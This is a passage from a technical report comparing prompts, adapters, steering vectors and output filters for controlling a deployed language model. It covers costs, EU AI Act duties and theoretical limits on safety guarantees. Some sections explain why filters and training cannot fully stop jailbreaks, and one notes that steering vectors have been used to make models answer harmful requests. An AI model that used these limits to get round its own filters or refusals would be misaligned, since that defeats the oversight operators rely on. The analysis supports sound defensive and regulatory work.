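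Preparing a vector is quick too. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) needed about 15 minutes on one H100 processor to prepare their method for seven tasks on Gemma-2 9B. Answers then took 0.46 seconds each instead of 0.45. The 15 minutes cover running the contrast pairs through the model, but not collecting the pairs (up to 1,000 per task) or searching for the right strength, which differed between tasks. Feng and colleagues found that 300 to 500 pairs worked about as well. A quick search for the strength on 100 examples took about five minutes for one task.

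### Lost optimisations and software upgrades

Most of the slowdown from steering comes from the software around it. Serving engines get much of their speed from CUDA graphs, which are prerecorded sequences of GPU operations, and research tools for editing activations usually bypass these graphs. When Blum and colleagues steered one layer using two popular tools, the average time per token rose by 154% with NNsight and 443% with TransformerLens. The same edit added 1.2% in their own system.

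A more complicated intervention can also lose these optimisations. EasySteer has a fast mode for simple vectors, but Blum and colleagues report that it doesn't support conditional steering. Complex interventions run in a slower mode that reduces throughput by up to 39%, which means up to 64% more computing per token. A gate added to reduce side effects could therefore add far more computing than the vector does. Blum and colleagues' own system runs conditional steering with less slowdown. Its throughput with six interventions active at once was 9.7% below that of ordinary vLLM.

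Sparse autoencoders add more latency. In the same system, running one on a single layer added 2.6% to 9.1% to the time per token, and running them on five layers added 13.5% to 42.8%.

Tools that work with activations also depend on details of the serving engine that change between versions. The defence system in *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) starts only with vLLM 0.19 and an engine component called the V1 model runner. It can't split a model over several processors or use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check. Ko and colleagues rebuilt vLLM Hook for the newer V2 model runner, so an operator couldn't use both tools on one server.

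Staying on an old engine version is a poor solution, because a new model may need a newer one, and upgrading the engine then means repairing the steering code. *vLLM-Lens* notes that the vLLM edition of NNsight supported a single vLLM release at the time and lacked the latest models. Whoever repairs the code has to understand both the model's layers and the engine, so an operator with only one such employee has no one to do the repairs when that employee leaves.

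Some of this work is getting easier. EasySteer automatically finds and wraps a model's layers for the designs it recognises. Blum and colleagues place the connections by hand for each new design, but describe this as relatively straightforward. vLLM-Lens reports that coding agents struggled to reason about vLLM's internals but could add new connections to the plug-in fairly easily.

### A budget for a million requests a day

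Suppose the shop handles a million requests a day and updates its model four times a year. It wants to stop its assistant from agreeing with false claims, and it compares the controls one at a time under these assumptions:

- The shop runs an open-weight model. Computing costs $0.50 per million input tokens, $0.05 if they are cached, and $2.50 per million output tokens.
- Each request has 500 input and 300 output tokens, so it costs $0.001 before any control. That is $365,000 a year.
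- The prompt adds 1,000 tokens of rules and examples, which are always cached.
- The adapter is merged into the weights, and each training run costs $200.
- The steering vector is fixed and adds 1.2% to computing costs.
- The filter is Claude Haiku 4.5. It reads the whole exchange and 200 tokens of rules, and replies with one token.
- A day of staff time costs $1,000.

The shop's computing prices are invented. The staff days below are guesses, because none of these papers measured staff time.

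| Control | Set-up days | Days per update (rebuild + retest) | Set-up and updates | Traffic | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 3 | 1 + 2 | $15,000 | $18,000 | $33,000 |
| Adapter | 15 | 4 + 4 | $48,000 | $0 | $48,000 |
| Steering vector | 40 | 10 + 5 | $100,000 | $4,000 | $104,000 |
| Output filter | 10 | 1 + 2 | $22,000 | $367,000 | $389,000 |

In the first year, steering would cost $40,000 + 4 × ($10,000 + $5,000) + 365 million × $0.000012, or about $104,000. Its traffic cost is less than a quarter of the prompt's, but its staff cost is almost seven times as high. In the second year, without the set-up, steering would cost about $64,000 and the prompt $30,000.

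The filter costs the most because a second model processes all the traffic. If a probe screened the traffic first and passed only 5.5% of it to the filter, as in Anthropic's system, the filter's traffic cost would fall to about $20,000. The shop would also have to pay for software that reads activations.

### What reverses the ranking

Changing one assumption at a time gives these totals:

| Changed assumption | Prompt | Adapter | Steering vector |
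|---|---|---|---|
| None | $33,000 | $48,000 | $104,000 |
| The prompt is never cached | $198,000 | $48,000 | $104,000 |
| Ten million requests a day | $198,000 | $48,000 | $144,000 |
| Steering adds 11% to computing costs | $33,000 | $48,000 | $140,000 |
| The adapter shares a server with many others, at 1.9 times the computing cost | $33,000 | $377,000 | $104,000 |
| Steering software already exists: 5 days' set-up, 4 days per update | $33,000 | $48,000 | $25,000 |

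Without caching, the prompt costs more than steering. But the shop can usually keep the cache working by putting the fixed text first, so caching is a fairly safe assumption.

More traffic also favours steering, which becomes cheaper than the prompt at about 6 million requests a day. But the cached prompt adds only 5% to the cost of a request, so steering that adds more than 5% is more expensive at any volume. The 11% in the table is the extra computing implied by Xu and colleagues' throughput loss on short outputs. Flow-based steering, at the rates Jin and colleagues measured on the 9B model, would add about $165,000 of computing a year. It scored 1.113 on AxBench for concepts it hadn't been trained on, against 1.091 for prompting, which is a small gain for that much money.

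The staff time assumption needs the closest scrutiny because it is large and uncertain. Most of the 40 days are for work on the serving software, which the shop could reuse for every later vector. Steering might be the cheapest of the three controls for a laboratory that already edits activations for research, or for an operator with twenty vectors to maintain. A company that wants one vector and has nobody who knows the engine may need more than 40 days. As coding agents take over more of this work, the cost of steering should fall more than the cost of prompting, which already needs little staff time.

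Supporters of steering also value how quickly it can be changed. Ko and colleagues argue that taking a model out of service to retrain it would badly disrupt the products that depend on it, whereas an operator can alter an intervention while the model runs. This is an advantage over fine-tuning, but much less of one over prompting, since a new system prompt also takes effect on the next request.

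Most operators use several controls, though the budget treats each one separately. With four controls, each release takes five test runs. If each control changes twice a year and the model changes four times, that is 12 releases and 60 runs. A run of seven tests, each with 2,000 requests, costs about $14 in computing, or $840 for the year. If someone spends half a day reading the failures from each run, the staff cost is $30,000, nearly as much as the whole prompt budget. Releasing several changes together reduces the cost but makes it harder to tell which change caused a failure.

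The formula also leaves out the cost of failures. Wu, who defends prompting on price, points out that users can override a prompt with jailbreaks, which some trained steering methods resist better. In the shop's budget, steering costs $71,000 a year more than the prompt. If steering prevented one more bad answer in every 10,000 requests, the shop would avoid 36,500 bad answers a year, and steering would be worth the extra money if each one cost the shop more than about $2. Few operators know their failure rates that precisely, and a test of 2,000 requests is far too small to detect a difference of one in 10,000.

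## Documenting and explaining a control to regulators

An operator may also have to explain its controls to a public authority. The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed rules on this. It regulates AI systems mainly by their use, and none of its articles mentions system prompts, activations or steering vectors. Applying the rules to a particular control therefore requires interpretation, which only the EU's Court of Justice can settle.

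Most duties in the Act fall on deployers and providers. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. A provider develops an AI system or a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. An operator that builds an assistant on another company's model can therefore be the provider of the assistant, while the other company remains the provider of the model.

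### Duties and dates

The Act's strictest rules apply to high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants, and Annex I lists laws on products, such as medical devices, that may contain high-risk AI. The Annex III rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

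| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Document general-purpose models, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data | Model providers | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Tell people that they are talking to an AI system | Providers of systems such as chatbots | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI-generated content | Providers of systems that generate it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems |
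| High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for the products in Annex I | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |

The law firm Steptoe points out that the postponement doesn't suspend duties that already applied. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

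The shop's customer-service assistant isn't a use listed in Annex III, so the high-risk rules don't apply to it. But if the shop also builds a tool that uses the same model to rank job applicants, that tool is high-risk, and the shop is both its provider and its deployer. The tool would be high-risk even if a manager made the final decision. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect a system's classification.

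A high-risk system already in service when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. If the shop launched the tool in 2027 and added a steering vector in 2028, the vector might end the exemption for the whole tool. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

### What the high-risk rules require

These are the provisions that matter most for controls:

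| Provision | Requirement, in summary |
|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | The provider documents how it built the system and modified any pre-trained model, with its design choices, data, signed test reports, known limitations and later changes |
| Article 12 | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Articles 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers keep the logs they control, normally for at least six months |
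| Article 13 | The provider gives deployers instructions that cover accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks |
| Article 14 | People can understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it |
| Article 15 | The system is accurate, robust and secure to a level that suits its purpose |

Of these provisions, the 2026 regulation changed only Article 11. The annotated copy in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that smaller firms may now fill in a simplified form, which the Commission still has to draw up. Firms with up to 749 employees can use it, subject to financial limits.

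None of these provisions distinguishes between kinds of control. The next table is an interpretation of what an operator would need to provide for each:

| Subject | Prompt | Filter | Adapter | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Full text, with a reason for each rule | Version, threshold and error rates | Base model, training examples and their origin | Contrast set, layer, strength and operation |
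| Logs | Version used for each request | Score and action taken | Version used for each request | Settings applied to each request |
| Instructions for deployers | Rules that the model often breaks | What it blocks by mistake | Tasks on which the model got worse | Other behaviours that it changes |
| Human oversight | Who may edit it | Who may release a blocked answer | How to return to the base model | Who may switch it off, and what happens then |
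| Robustness | Users who try to override it | Text written to get past it | Poisoned training examples | A replaced vector file, or requests that keep a gate closed |

A checksum and a file of numbers would probably not be enough to document a vector. The European Commission's *Recital 71* explains that authorities need comprehensible information about how a system works and how its provider developed it. An authority can't get this from thousands of numbers, so the provider would have to describe the examples it used to compute the vector and the effects it measured.

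Under *Article 12*, logs must help to identify situations that could create a risk or lead to a substantial modification of the system. If the provider assessed the system only at strengths up to −12, the log should therefore show events such as a request that overrides the default with −20.

The article doesn't require that requests can be replayed, so a provider could comply with logs that are insufficient to reproduce an answer. Six months is also longer than some models remain available. An operator that wants to replay old requests also has to keep the old weights and vectors, which it can't do with a closed model.

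Human oversight of a steered model requires both a way to switch off the steering vector and a way to stop the system safely. An operator can switch off the vector by changing one setting, but this returns the model to its unsteered behaviour, which the operator may have added the vector to correct. The operator therefore also needs a plan for handling requests while the vector is off.

### Whether a control is a substantial modification

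A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the requirements, after a substantial modification. A change to a system already in service is substantial, whatever technique is used to make it, if the original assessment didn't foresee or plan for it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

Suppose the shop adds a vector that makes the ranking tool explain its choices more briefly. If the original assessment covered this vector over a stated range of strengths, using it within that range isn't a substantial modification. If the assessment didn't cover it, adding it probably still wouldn't be a substantial modification as long as it only shortened the explanations. It probably would be one if the vector also changed which applicants reached the shortlist or made the tool less accurate for one group.

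The shop can't tell which case it is in without testing, because steering vectors often change behaviours other than their target. In the SteeringSafety tests, these side effects included changes in measures of implicit bias, which would matter a great deal in recruitment.

Other controls can also be substantial modifications. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, proposes that official guidance sort changes by where they occur:

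- the model, for example through fine-tuning on different data
- the system around it, for example through a revised system prompt that unlocks new capabilities
- its safeguards, for example through a new filter or safety threshold
- the organisation, for example through a change in who oversees the system

The list doesn't mention steering, which could belong in any of the first three groups. Adding a constant vector with separate code looks like a change to the system, but storing the same vector as a bias looks like a change to the model. If guidance treated the two differently, operators could choose whichever form had lighter requirements. Classifying changes by their measured effects would avoid this.

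Schnurr also describes a hospital where a routine update to a system that scores surgical risk makes a separate alarm system less reliable, even though nobody has changed the alarm, because the alarm uses those scores. A steering vector can likewise make a probe less reliable if the probe reads the steered activations, so the operator should assess the two together.

EU guidance on product rules allows a provider to skip tests of anything a change doesn't affect. This saves more work with a filter than with a steering vector, because a new filter leaves the model's own answers unchanged and old tests of them remain valid, while a vector could affect almost any answer.

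A provider that expects to adjust a vector can reduce the uncertainty by including a range of strengths, the tests and the pass limits in its first assessment. It has to test the whole range, because the exception covers only changes that the provider foresaw and assessed. Future official guidance may also help. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, report that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk, and that guidance on compliance is to follow.

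### When an operator becomes a provider

Suppose the shop had bought the ranking tool from a vendor instead of building it. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer takes over the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

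A shop that added its own vector to the vendor's tool could therefore become responsible for documenting the whole tool. The vendor would have to supply technical documentation, describe known failures and give the shop targeted access for testing. The article doesn't specify whether that access includes activations. In the third case, a vendor can avoid these duties by clearly stating in advance that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

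A prompt can also make an operator a provider. In one of Schnurr's examples, a company uses a prompt template to have a general-purpose system rank CVs into a shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the system a new purpose, even though it hasn't altered the underlying model. A shop, however, could steer every layer of its customer-service model without making the assistant high-risk. Operators therefore can't reliably tell what legal duties they have from how deeply a control reaches into the model.

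The general-purpose model has separate rules. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider of the result only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, the Commission looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. A common estimate for training is

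compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

For Llama-3.1-70B, with about 15 trillion training tokens, this gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ training operations and a threshold of 2.1 × 10²⁴. Computing a steering vector takes about a third as much computation per token as training, because the text is run through the model without computing gradients.

| Change | Tokens processed | Operations | Share of the threshold |
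|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter: three passes over 5,000 examples of 500 tokens | 7.5 million | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1 in 670,000 |
| Vector: one pass over 2,000 texts of 300 tokens | 600,000 | 8.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 25 million |

Even the last row may overstate the vector's share, because the Commission counts compute that contributes to updating a model's parameters, and subtracting one average activation from another doesn't update any parameters.

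Compute is a weak indicator of how much a change matters. DLA Piper's blog Technology's Legal Edge reports cases in which fine-tuning quickly had a material effect on a model's capabilities, even with a fairly small dataset. Steering is a more extreme example. Cao and colleagues used steering vectors to make models answer many more harmful requests, and the compute this took would fall far below the threshold. An operator that did the same could argue that it hadn't become a provider, although it had plainly increased the model's risk. The guidelines aren't binding, so a court could give more weight to the change's effect than to the compute used.

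Most operators fall below the threshold, so they can prompt, fine-tune or steer a general-purpose model without taking on its provider's duties. Those who cross it have to document only their own modification. The threshold does not affect the separate rules for high-risk systems, under which a change that used almost no compute can still be substantial.

### Safeguards named in EU rules

EU rules mention behaviour-level controls more often than activation-level ones. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that lack reasonable safeguards against generating sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, where such output is reasonably foreseeable. The regulation's examples of safeguards include refusal training, safe prompt design, output controls and content filters, but no controls on activations.

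Providers can follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties. For the most capable models, its examples of safety measures include fine-tuning a model to refuse and filtering inputs and outputs. Steering could also qualify, because the list is open and includes "changing the model behaviour in the interests of safety". It would have to withstand jailbreaks and similar attacks.

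A company that signs the Code must give the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model, including its system prompt. The Code does not separately require companies to supply steering vectors. However, the report must describe every safety measure and its limitations, so it should cover a vector that makes the model refuse questions about weapons. A company could more easily leave out a vector that only sets the model's tone, even though vectors built from harmless examples can weaken refusals. Companies would do better to report every vector in the released model.

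An operator that relies on steering has fewer official examples to point to and will probably have to explain more, at least until regulators have seen some cases. But being on the lists doesn't make prompts and filters legally safer than steering. For example, a filter that misses most attacks still wouldn't satisfy the rules.

### Demands in the United States

In the United States, the newest federal commitments concern how companies organise safety work, and they cover only six companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the White House accord of September 2026 as voluntary. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates agreed on December 3:

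- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It is also to announce a process for internal controls that monitor models' alignment and stop them from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls. It will also aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

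*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) also reports the January dates for standards and board reviews. A probe that monitors an agent for unauthorised actions would fit the description of these controls well, but a steering vector by itself would not, because it changes a model without monitoring anything.

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. METR (2025) annotated a framework to show which parts come from SB 53 and which from the EU's Code. A company could therefore use much of one document for both. Neither the Code nor SB 53 requires a business like the shop to document a steering vector.

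### A documentation file for one vector

The shop has no legal duty to document the vector in its customer-service assistant in this much detail. It keeps a file anyway, since it may later use steering in the applicant-ranking tool. All the entries below are invented:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and version | sycophancy-v4, checksum c27e… |
| Responsible person | Head of customer systems; the deputy acts in their absence |
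| Purpose | Make the assistant correct customers' false claims about orders, prices and returns |
| Not approved for | Any other product, including the applicant-ranking tool |
| Model | Open-weight model with 64 layers and activations of 5,120 numbers; checksum recorded |
| Contrast set | 400 pairs of answers to the same messages, one sycophantic and one honest; equal numbers in each group open by agreeing |
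| Calculation | Difference of means over the answer tokens, scaled to length 1 |
| Where it acts | Layer 26, on the last prompt token and every generated token |
| Strength | −12 by addition, about 12% of the typical activation length; requests cannot override it |
| Main test | Corrects 89% of false claims, compared with 82% without the vector; 2,000 requests |
| Known side effects | Contradicts 4% of true claims, compared with 3% without the vector |
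| Other safety results | Answers 1% of harmful requests with or without the vector; attack probe retrained on steered activations |
| Not tested | Languages other than English; conversations longer than 30 turns |
| Change history | v1 rejected: contradicted 11% of true claims. v2 not released: trial of a new contrast set. v3 used on the previous model at −3. v4 rejected at −15: contradicted 6% of true claims. v4 approved at −12 |
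| Off switch | Set the strength to 0, which takes effect on the next request; any shift manager may do this |
| When it is off | Staff answer questions about returns, because the unsteered assistant misses the 85% limit |
| Evidence | Dated and signed test reports, with the contrast set and all failed answers |
| Next review | After any change to the model, prompt, probe or serving software, and at least every six months |

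The rejected versions are some of the most useful entries. They show a regulator that the shop did not choose −12 arbitrarily and knows how the vector fails. They also help whoever takes over the file, who might otherwise try −15 again to correct a few more customers.

The "Not approved for" entry is meant to prevent the shop from reusing the vector in the ranking tool without further testing. The shop tested the vector only on customers, but someone might want to use it on applicants because they also make claims about themselves. Before doing that, the shop would need to run new tests, including a comparison of results between groups of applicants, and decide whether the vector was a substantial modification.

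The file also lists what the shop didn't test. Otherwise, a reader could take a missing result for Polish, for example, to mean there was no problem.

A file for a prompt or an adapter could have nearly the same fields. For a prompt, the full text would replace the contrast set, layer and strength. For an adapter, the file would instead need the training examples, the model that wrote them and the instructions given to that model, because training data can pass on preferences that no one reading it would notice. Both files would still include the tests, side effects, history and responsible person.

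### Explaining each control in two sentences

An official, a customer or the shop's own director may want a shorter answer than the file. Suppose the shop used each control separately to stop the assistant from agreeing with false claims. With results from its invented tests, it could explain them as follows:

| Control | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Before each conversation, we give the assistant written instructions, including one to correct customers who have the facts wrong. In our tests it did so 87% of the time. |
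| Filter | A second program checks each answer and blocks any that confirms a returns period we don't offer. It misses some wrong answers and blocks some correct ones. |
| Adapter | We trained the assistant further on example conversations in which it corrects customers who are wrong. It now corrects them more often, but it may also have learned things from the examples that we didn't intend. |
| Steering vector | While the assistant writes, we adjust some of the numbers it computes, using a pattern that separated flattering answers from honest ones in our examples. In our tests it then corrected 89% of false claims instead of 82%, but it also contradicted customers who were right slightly more often. |

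The explanation of the filter is the best of the four. It is clear and true, and a listener can picture what the program does without knowing anything about language models. Adding the filter's error rates would make it more informative.

The prompt's explanation is also clear and true, but it can make people too confident. They know what it is like to follow an instruction, and may assume that the assistant does the same thing. They can understand the instruction because it is in English, but that tells them little about how the model processes it. The explanation therefore needs to include the 87% figure.

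The first sentence about the adapter is clear and true, but on its own it wrongly suggests that the examples fully determine what the model learned. The second sentence corrects this. Saying only "we taught it our returns policy" would be clearer but probably false, since the model may have learned only to disagree more often.

The steering vector is the hardest control to explain both clearly and truthfully. The table's description is true, but "a pattern" means little to someone who hasn't seen an activation. "We turned down its tendency to flatter" would be easier to understand, but it presents the vector's label as an established fact. The shop could have written the same sentence about v1, which made the assistant contradict 11% of true claims and had probably reduced agreement of every kind.

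An attractive but false explanation can have legal consequences. The AI Office can order companies to provide access and explanations for the systems it supervises, and it can fine them for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. These include systems whose provider also built the underlying model. The shop uses another company's model, so it would normally answer to a national authority, but it has the same reason to choose an accurate explanation, even if it is less elegant.

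Regulators could accept a control without fully understanding how it works. They already approve some medicines this way, relying on trials of their benefits and side effects. They could likewise judge a vector by the shop's tests. Those tests matter more for a vector than for a filter, whose basic operation is easy to understand.

An applicant whom the ranking tool rejects would need an explanation that none of the four provides. The Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The shop would have to tell the applicant how the ranking affected the shortlist and which parts of the application counted against them.

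## What controls on text and training can guarantee

A customer or regulator may want more than a good test score. An operator could offer three kinds of guarantee:

- A hard guarantee means that a forbidden output cannot occur.
- A statistical guarantee means that the failure rate is below a stated limit, with a stated confidence, for requests from a stated distribution.
- A worst-case guarantee means that no input succeeds in making the control fail, even if an attacker chose it. In practice it often allows a small probability of failure, with a limit that holds for every input.

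A statistical guarantee can hold even if the model always fails on certain inputs. If the shop's assistant fails on at most 0.1% of requests, it may still fail every time on a wording that customers rarely use. An attacker who finds that wording can use it in every request.

### Why training gives no hard guarantee

The softmax function at the end of a language model computes each token's probability from its score z:

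p(token) = exp(z) / (sum of exp(z) over all tokens)

A language model calculates each token's probability from the exponential of its score. The exponential of a finite number is always above zero, so every token keeps some probability, and so does every text. Fine-tuning and system prompts only change the scores, so they can make a text very unlikely but not impossible. If two tokens score 10 and 0, the second has a probability of about 0.00005. Widening the gap to 20 reduces this to about 2 in a billion. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, likewise note that training a model to be safe leaves a small probability of harmful output.

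Sampling settings can remove unlikely tokens. At temperature 0, each prompt has only one possible answer, apart from rounding differences. But a different prompt gives the tokens different scores, and nobody can check every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain conditions some prompt will bring out the unwanted behaviour. They treat the model as a mixture of an ill-behaved part and a well-behaved part:

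P = α · P(ill-behaved) + (1 − α) · P(well-behaved)

The theorem assumes that α is above zero, that the ill-behaved part behaves badly whatever the prompt, and that its text stays distinguishable from the other part's text by at least an amount β per sentence. Some prompt then brings the model's average behaviour to within ε of the ill-behaved part's level, and its length in sentences is

(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β

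Wolf and colleagues' experiments with Llama models suggest that log(1/α) is 18 to 30 and β is 5 to 20. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives one to seven sentences. Making the ill-behaved part a million times rarer would add only 0.7 to 2.8 sentences.

A system prompt helps, but the length of the input needed to overcome it grows only in proportion to the system prompt's own length. Generating n answers and keeping the best one adds log(n)/β sentences to that length. A strict limit on input length could therefore be a barrier in theory.

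These premises require a model to contain a distinct part that always behaves badly. Softmax gives every text some probability, but that doesn't guarantee such a part exists. Nobody can extract one from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used models fine-tuned to behave badly as stand-ins. The theorem, which doesn't cover steering, is good evidence that making a behaviour rare doesn't stop attackers from eliciting it, but it doesn't prove that every model has a short prompt for every bad behaviour.

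### Filters that judge meaning

A filter can block an answer however the model came to write it. But Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can do this perfectly if it has to judge what a text means, so such a filter cannot supply the missing guarantee. Their first argument applies Rice's theorem, a classic result about what algorithms can determine, to answers that contain programs.

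No filter can recognise every harmful program without ever blocking a harmless one. For any program A, one can write a program B that first simulates A and then deletes the shop's customer database. B is harmful only if A eventually finishes, so a perfect filter could tell whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this result doesn't strictly apply in practice, because real computers have limited memory and real answers have limited length. Their second argument does cover answers of limited length. Suppose that whether an answer is permissible depends on what its reader can recover from it, and that the filter doesn't know what the reader can recover. Under their assumptions, the only consistent policies are then to permit every answer or none.

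Amer, Kinczel and Long prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) that, for a model that can produce any text, a perfect filter exists exactly when some algorithm can decide whether a text breaks the policy. If there is no such algorithm, every filter that blocks all forbidden texts also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) adds that no finite blacklist can cover a set of dangerous programs defined by what they do.

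The theorem matters less in practice than it may seem to. If answers have a maximum length, there are finitely many possible answers, so a perfect filter exists in principle, although no general method can construct it from the length limit. Amer and colleagues also point out that a filter can make infinitely many errors and still have a very low average error rate, because most of the texts it misjudges may never occur.

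In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) examine whether a filter can work with a realistic amount of computing. Their main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, meaning problems that are quick to set but take a known amount of computing to solve. Under this assumption, some models have harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones. Two further versions cover slower filters and need weaker cryptographic assumptions, but they require a model that cooperates with the attacker.

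Their result for output filters holds even if the filter uses more computation than the model. For every model, they construct a second model with a similar running time, and define a standard of harm by which the second model's outputs are harmful. No efficient filter can tell these outputs from the first model's. The result matters most where harm is difficult to judge, as with a long business plan, and doesn't apply to a filter that looks for an address.

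Ball and colleagues' theorems rule out a filter that works in front of every model, so a vendor that sells one product for all models can't truthfully promise that it catches everything. The paper concludes more broadly that filters outside a model can't make it safe. The theorems don't establish this for every model, because they concern specially constructed models, and the operator's own model may not be like them.

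*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) examines filters combined with training that makes harmful answers less likely but not impossible. If the filter has limited computing power, some harmful answers can still get through even as the filter improves. The paper presents its measured rates as evidence about the systems it tested, not as minimum rates for all systems.

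### Hard guarantees for formats and actions

Constrained decoding makes it impossible for a model to produce text outside a chosen grammar. Before the software draws each token, it sets the probability of every token that would break the grammar to zero and rescales the rest. This acts on the model's output probabilities, so it needs no access to activations. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) reports that commercial providers such as OpenAI offer constrained decoding through their APIs.

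Suppose the shop's assistant fills in a form with a field for the returns period, which must be a number. The model gives a probability of 0.6 to a quotation mark, 0.3 to 30 and 0.1 to 90. A quotation mark would start a piece of text, so the software removes it, which raises the probability of 30 to 0.75 and of 90 to 0.25. This guarantees that the field will contain a number, but the number may be wrong.

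Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, measured this difference on 14 tasks with five small models. Without constraints, between 78.6% and 100% of each model's outputs had the required structure. With constraints, all of them did. The content also improved, but remained imperfect:

| Model | Content score without constraints | Content score with XGrammar |
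|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 0.771 | 0.986 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.777 | 0.991 |
| Qwen, 0.6 billion | 0.871 | 0.943 |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion | 0.929 | 1.000 |
| Qwen, 4 billion | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In one task, a model had to search the web and then send an email. The smallest Qwen model only searched, with or without constraints, because the grammar allowed a single action. A Llama model did both, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5.", which still got full marks.

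XGrammar, one of the two tools Chavan tested, needed 4 to 8 milliseconds to prepare each grammar and slowed four of the five models by less than 4%. Guaranteeing the format of an answer therefore adds little delay. But the guarantee covers only the rules the tool enforces, and an answer that reaches its length limit may stop before the form is complete.

An operator can also get a hard guarantee about actions. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can stop every forbidden action without stopping any permitted one, provided the operator lists the forbidden actions and the monitor sees each action and can stop it in time. The shop could have its payment software reject any refund above €100. No prompt can change that limit, because the payment software enforces it.

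The same approach works for the shop's rule about addresses. If the database returns only the address of the customer who has logged in, the assistant can't look up anyone else's. The guarantee would not cover an adapter trained on old conversations that contain addresses, since the model might have memorised some of them.

This approach fails when a permitted action has harmful content. A monitor can stop the assistant from sending emails, but if the assistant is allowed to send them, the monitor has to assess their meaning.

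### A limit that holds for every prompt

Domain certification limits how likely a model is to write a given off-topic text, whatever the prompt. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, pair the main model with a small guide model trained only on the permitted subject. The guide never receives the user's prompt, so an attacker can't prompt it directly.

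The main model proposes an answer y with N tokens to a prompt x. Let L(y, x) be the probability that the main model gives this answer, and G(y) the guide's probability for the same text. The system accepts the answer only if

L(y, x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y)

where the operator chooses k. Otherwise it tries again, up to T times, and then declines to answer. An attempt can produce y only if y passes this test, so its probability per attempt is at most the right-hand side. With T attempts, the limit is

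probability of y ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y)

The prompt x doesn't appear in the limit, so it holds for every prompt.

For example, if k = 5, T = 1 and answers have 20 tokens, then 2^(kN) is 2¹⁰⁰. If the guide gives an off-topic answer a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰, the system produces it with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about 10⁻³⁰. If the guide gives an on-topic answer a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰, the limit is 2⁴⁰, which is above 1 and so doesn't restrict the answer.

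Tighter limits make the system reject more good answers. Emde and colleagues tested a medical assistant based on Llama-3-8B, and set the limit for the most likely text in a collection of off-topic answers:

| Limit on each off-topic text in the collection | Medical questions answered correctly and accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

An operator who handles a million requests a day and would accept a particular off-topic answer once a year needs to limit its probability to about 3 × 10⁻⁹ per request, which is between the last two rows.

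The limit applies to each text separately. Ten billion forbidden texts with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰ each could together have a probability of 1, and there are far more than ten billion ways to write an off-topic answer. Emde and colleagues could check only a finite collection of such answers, so they don't guarantee that the total probability of going off topic is small.

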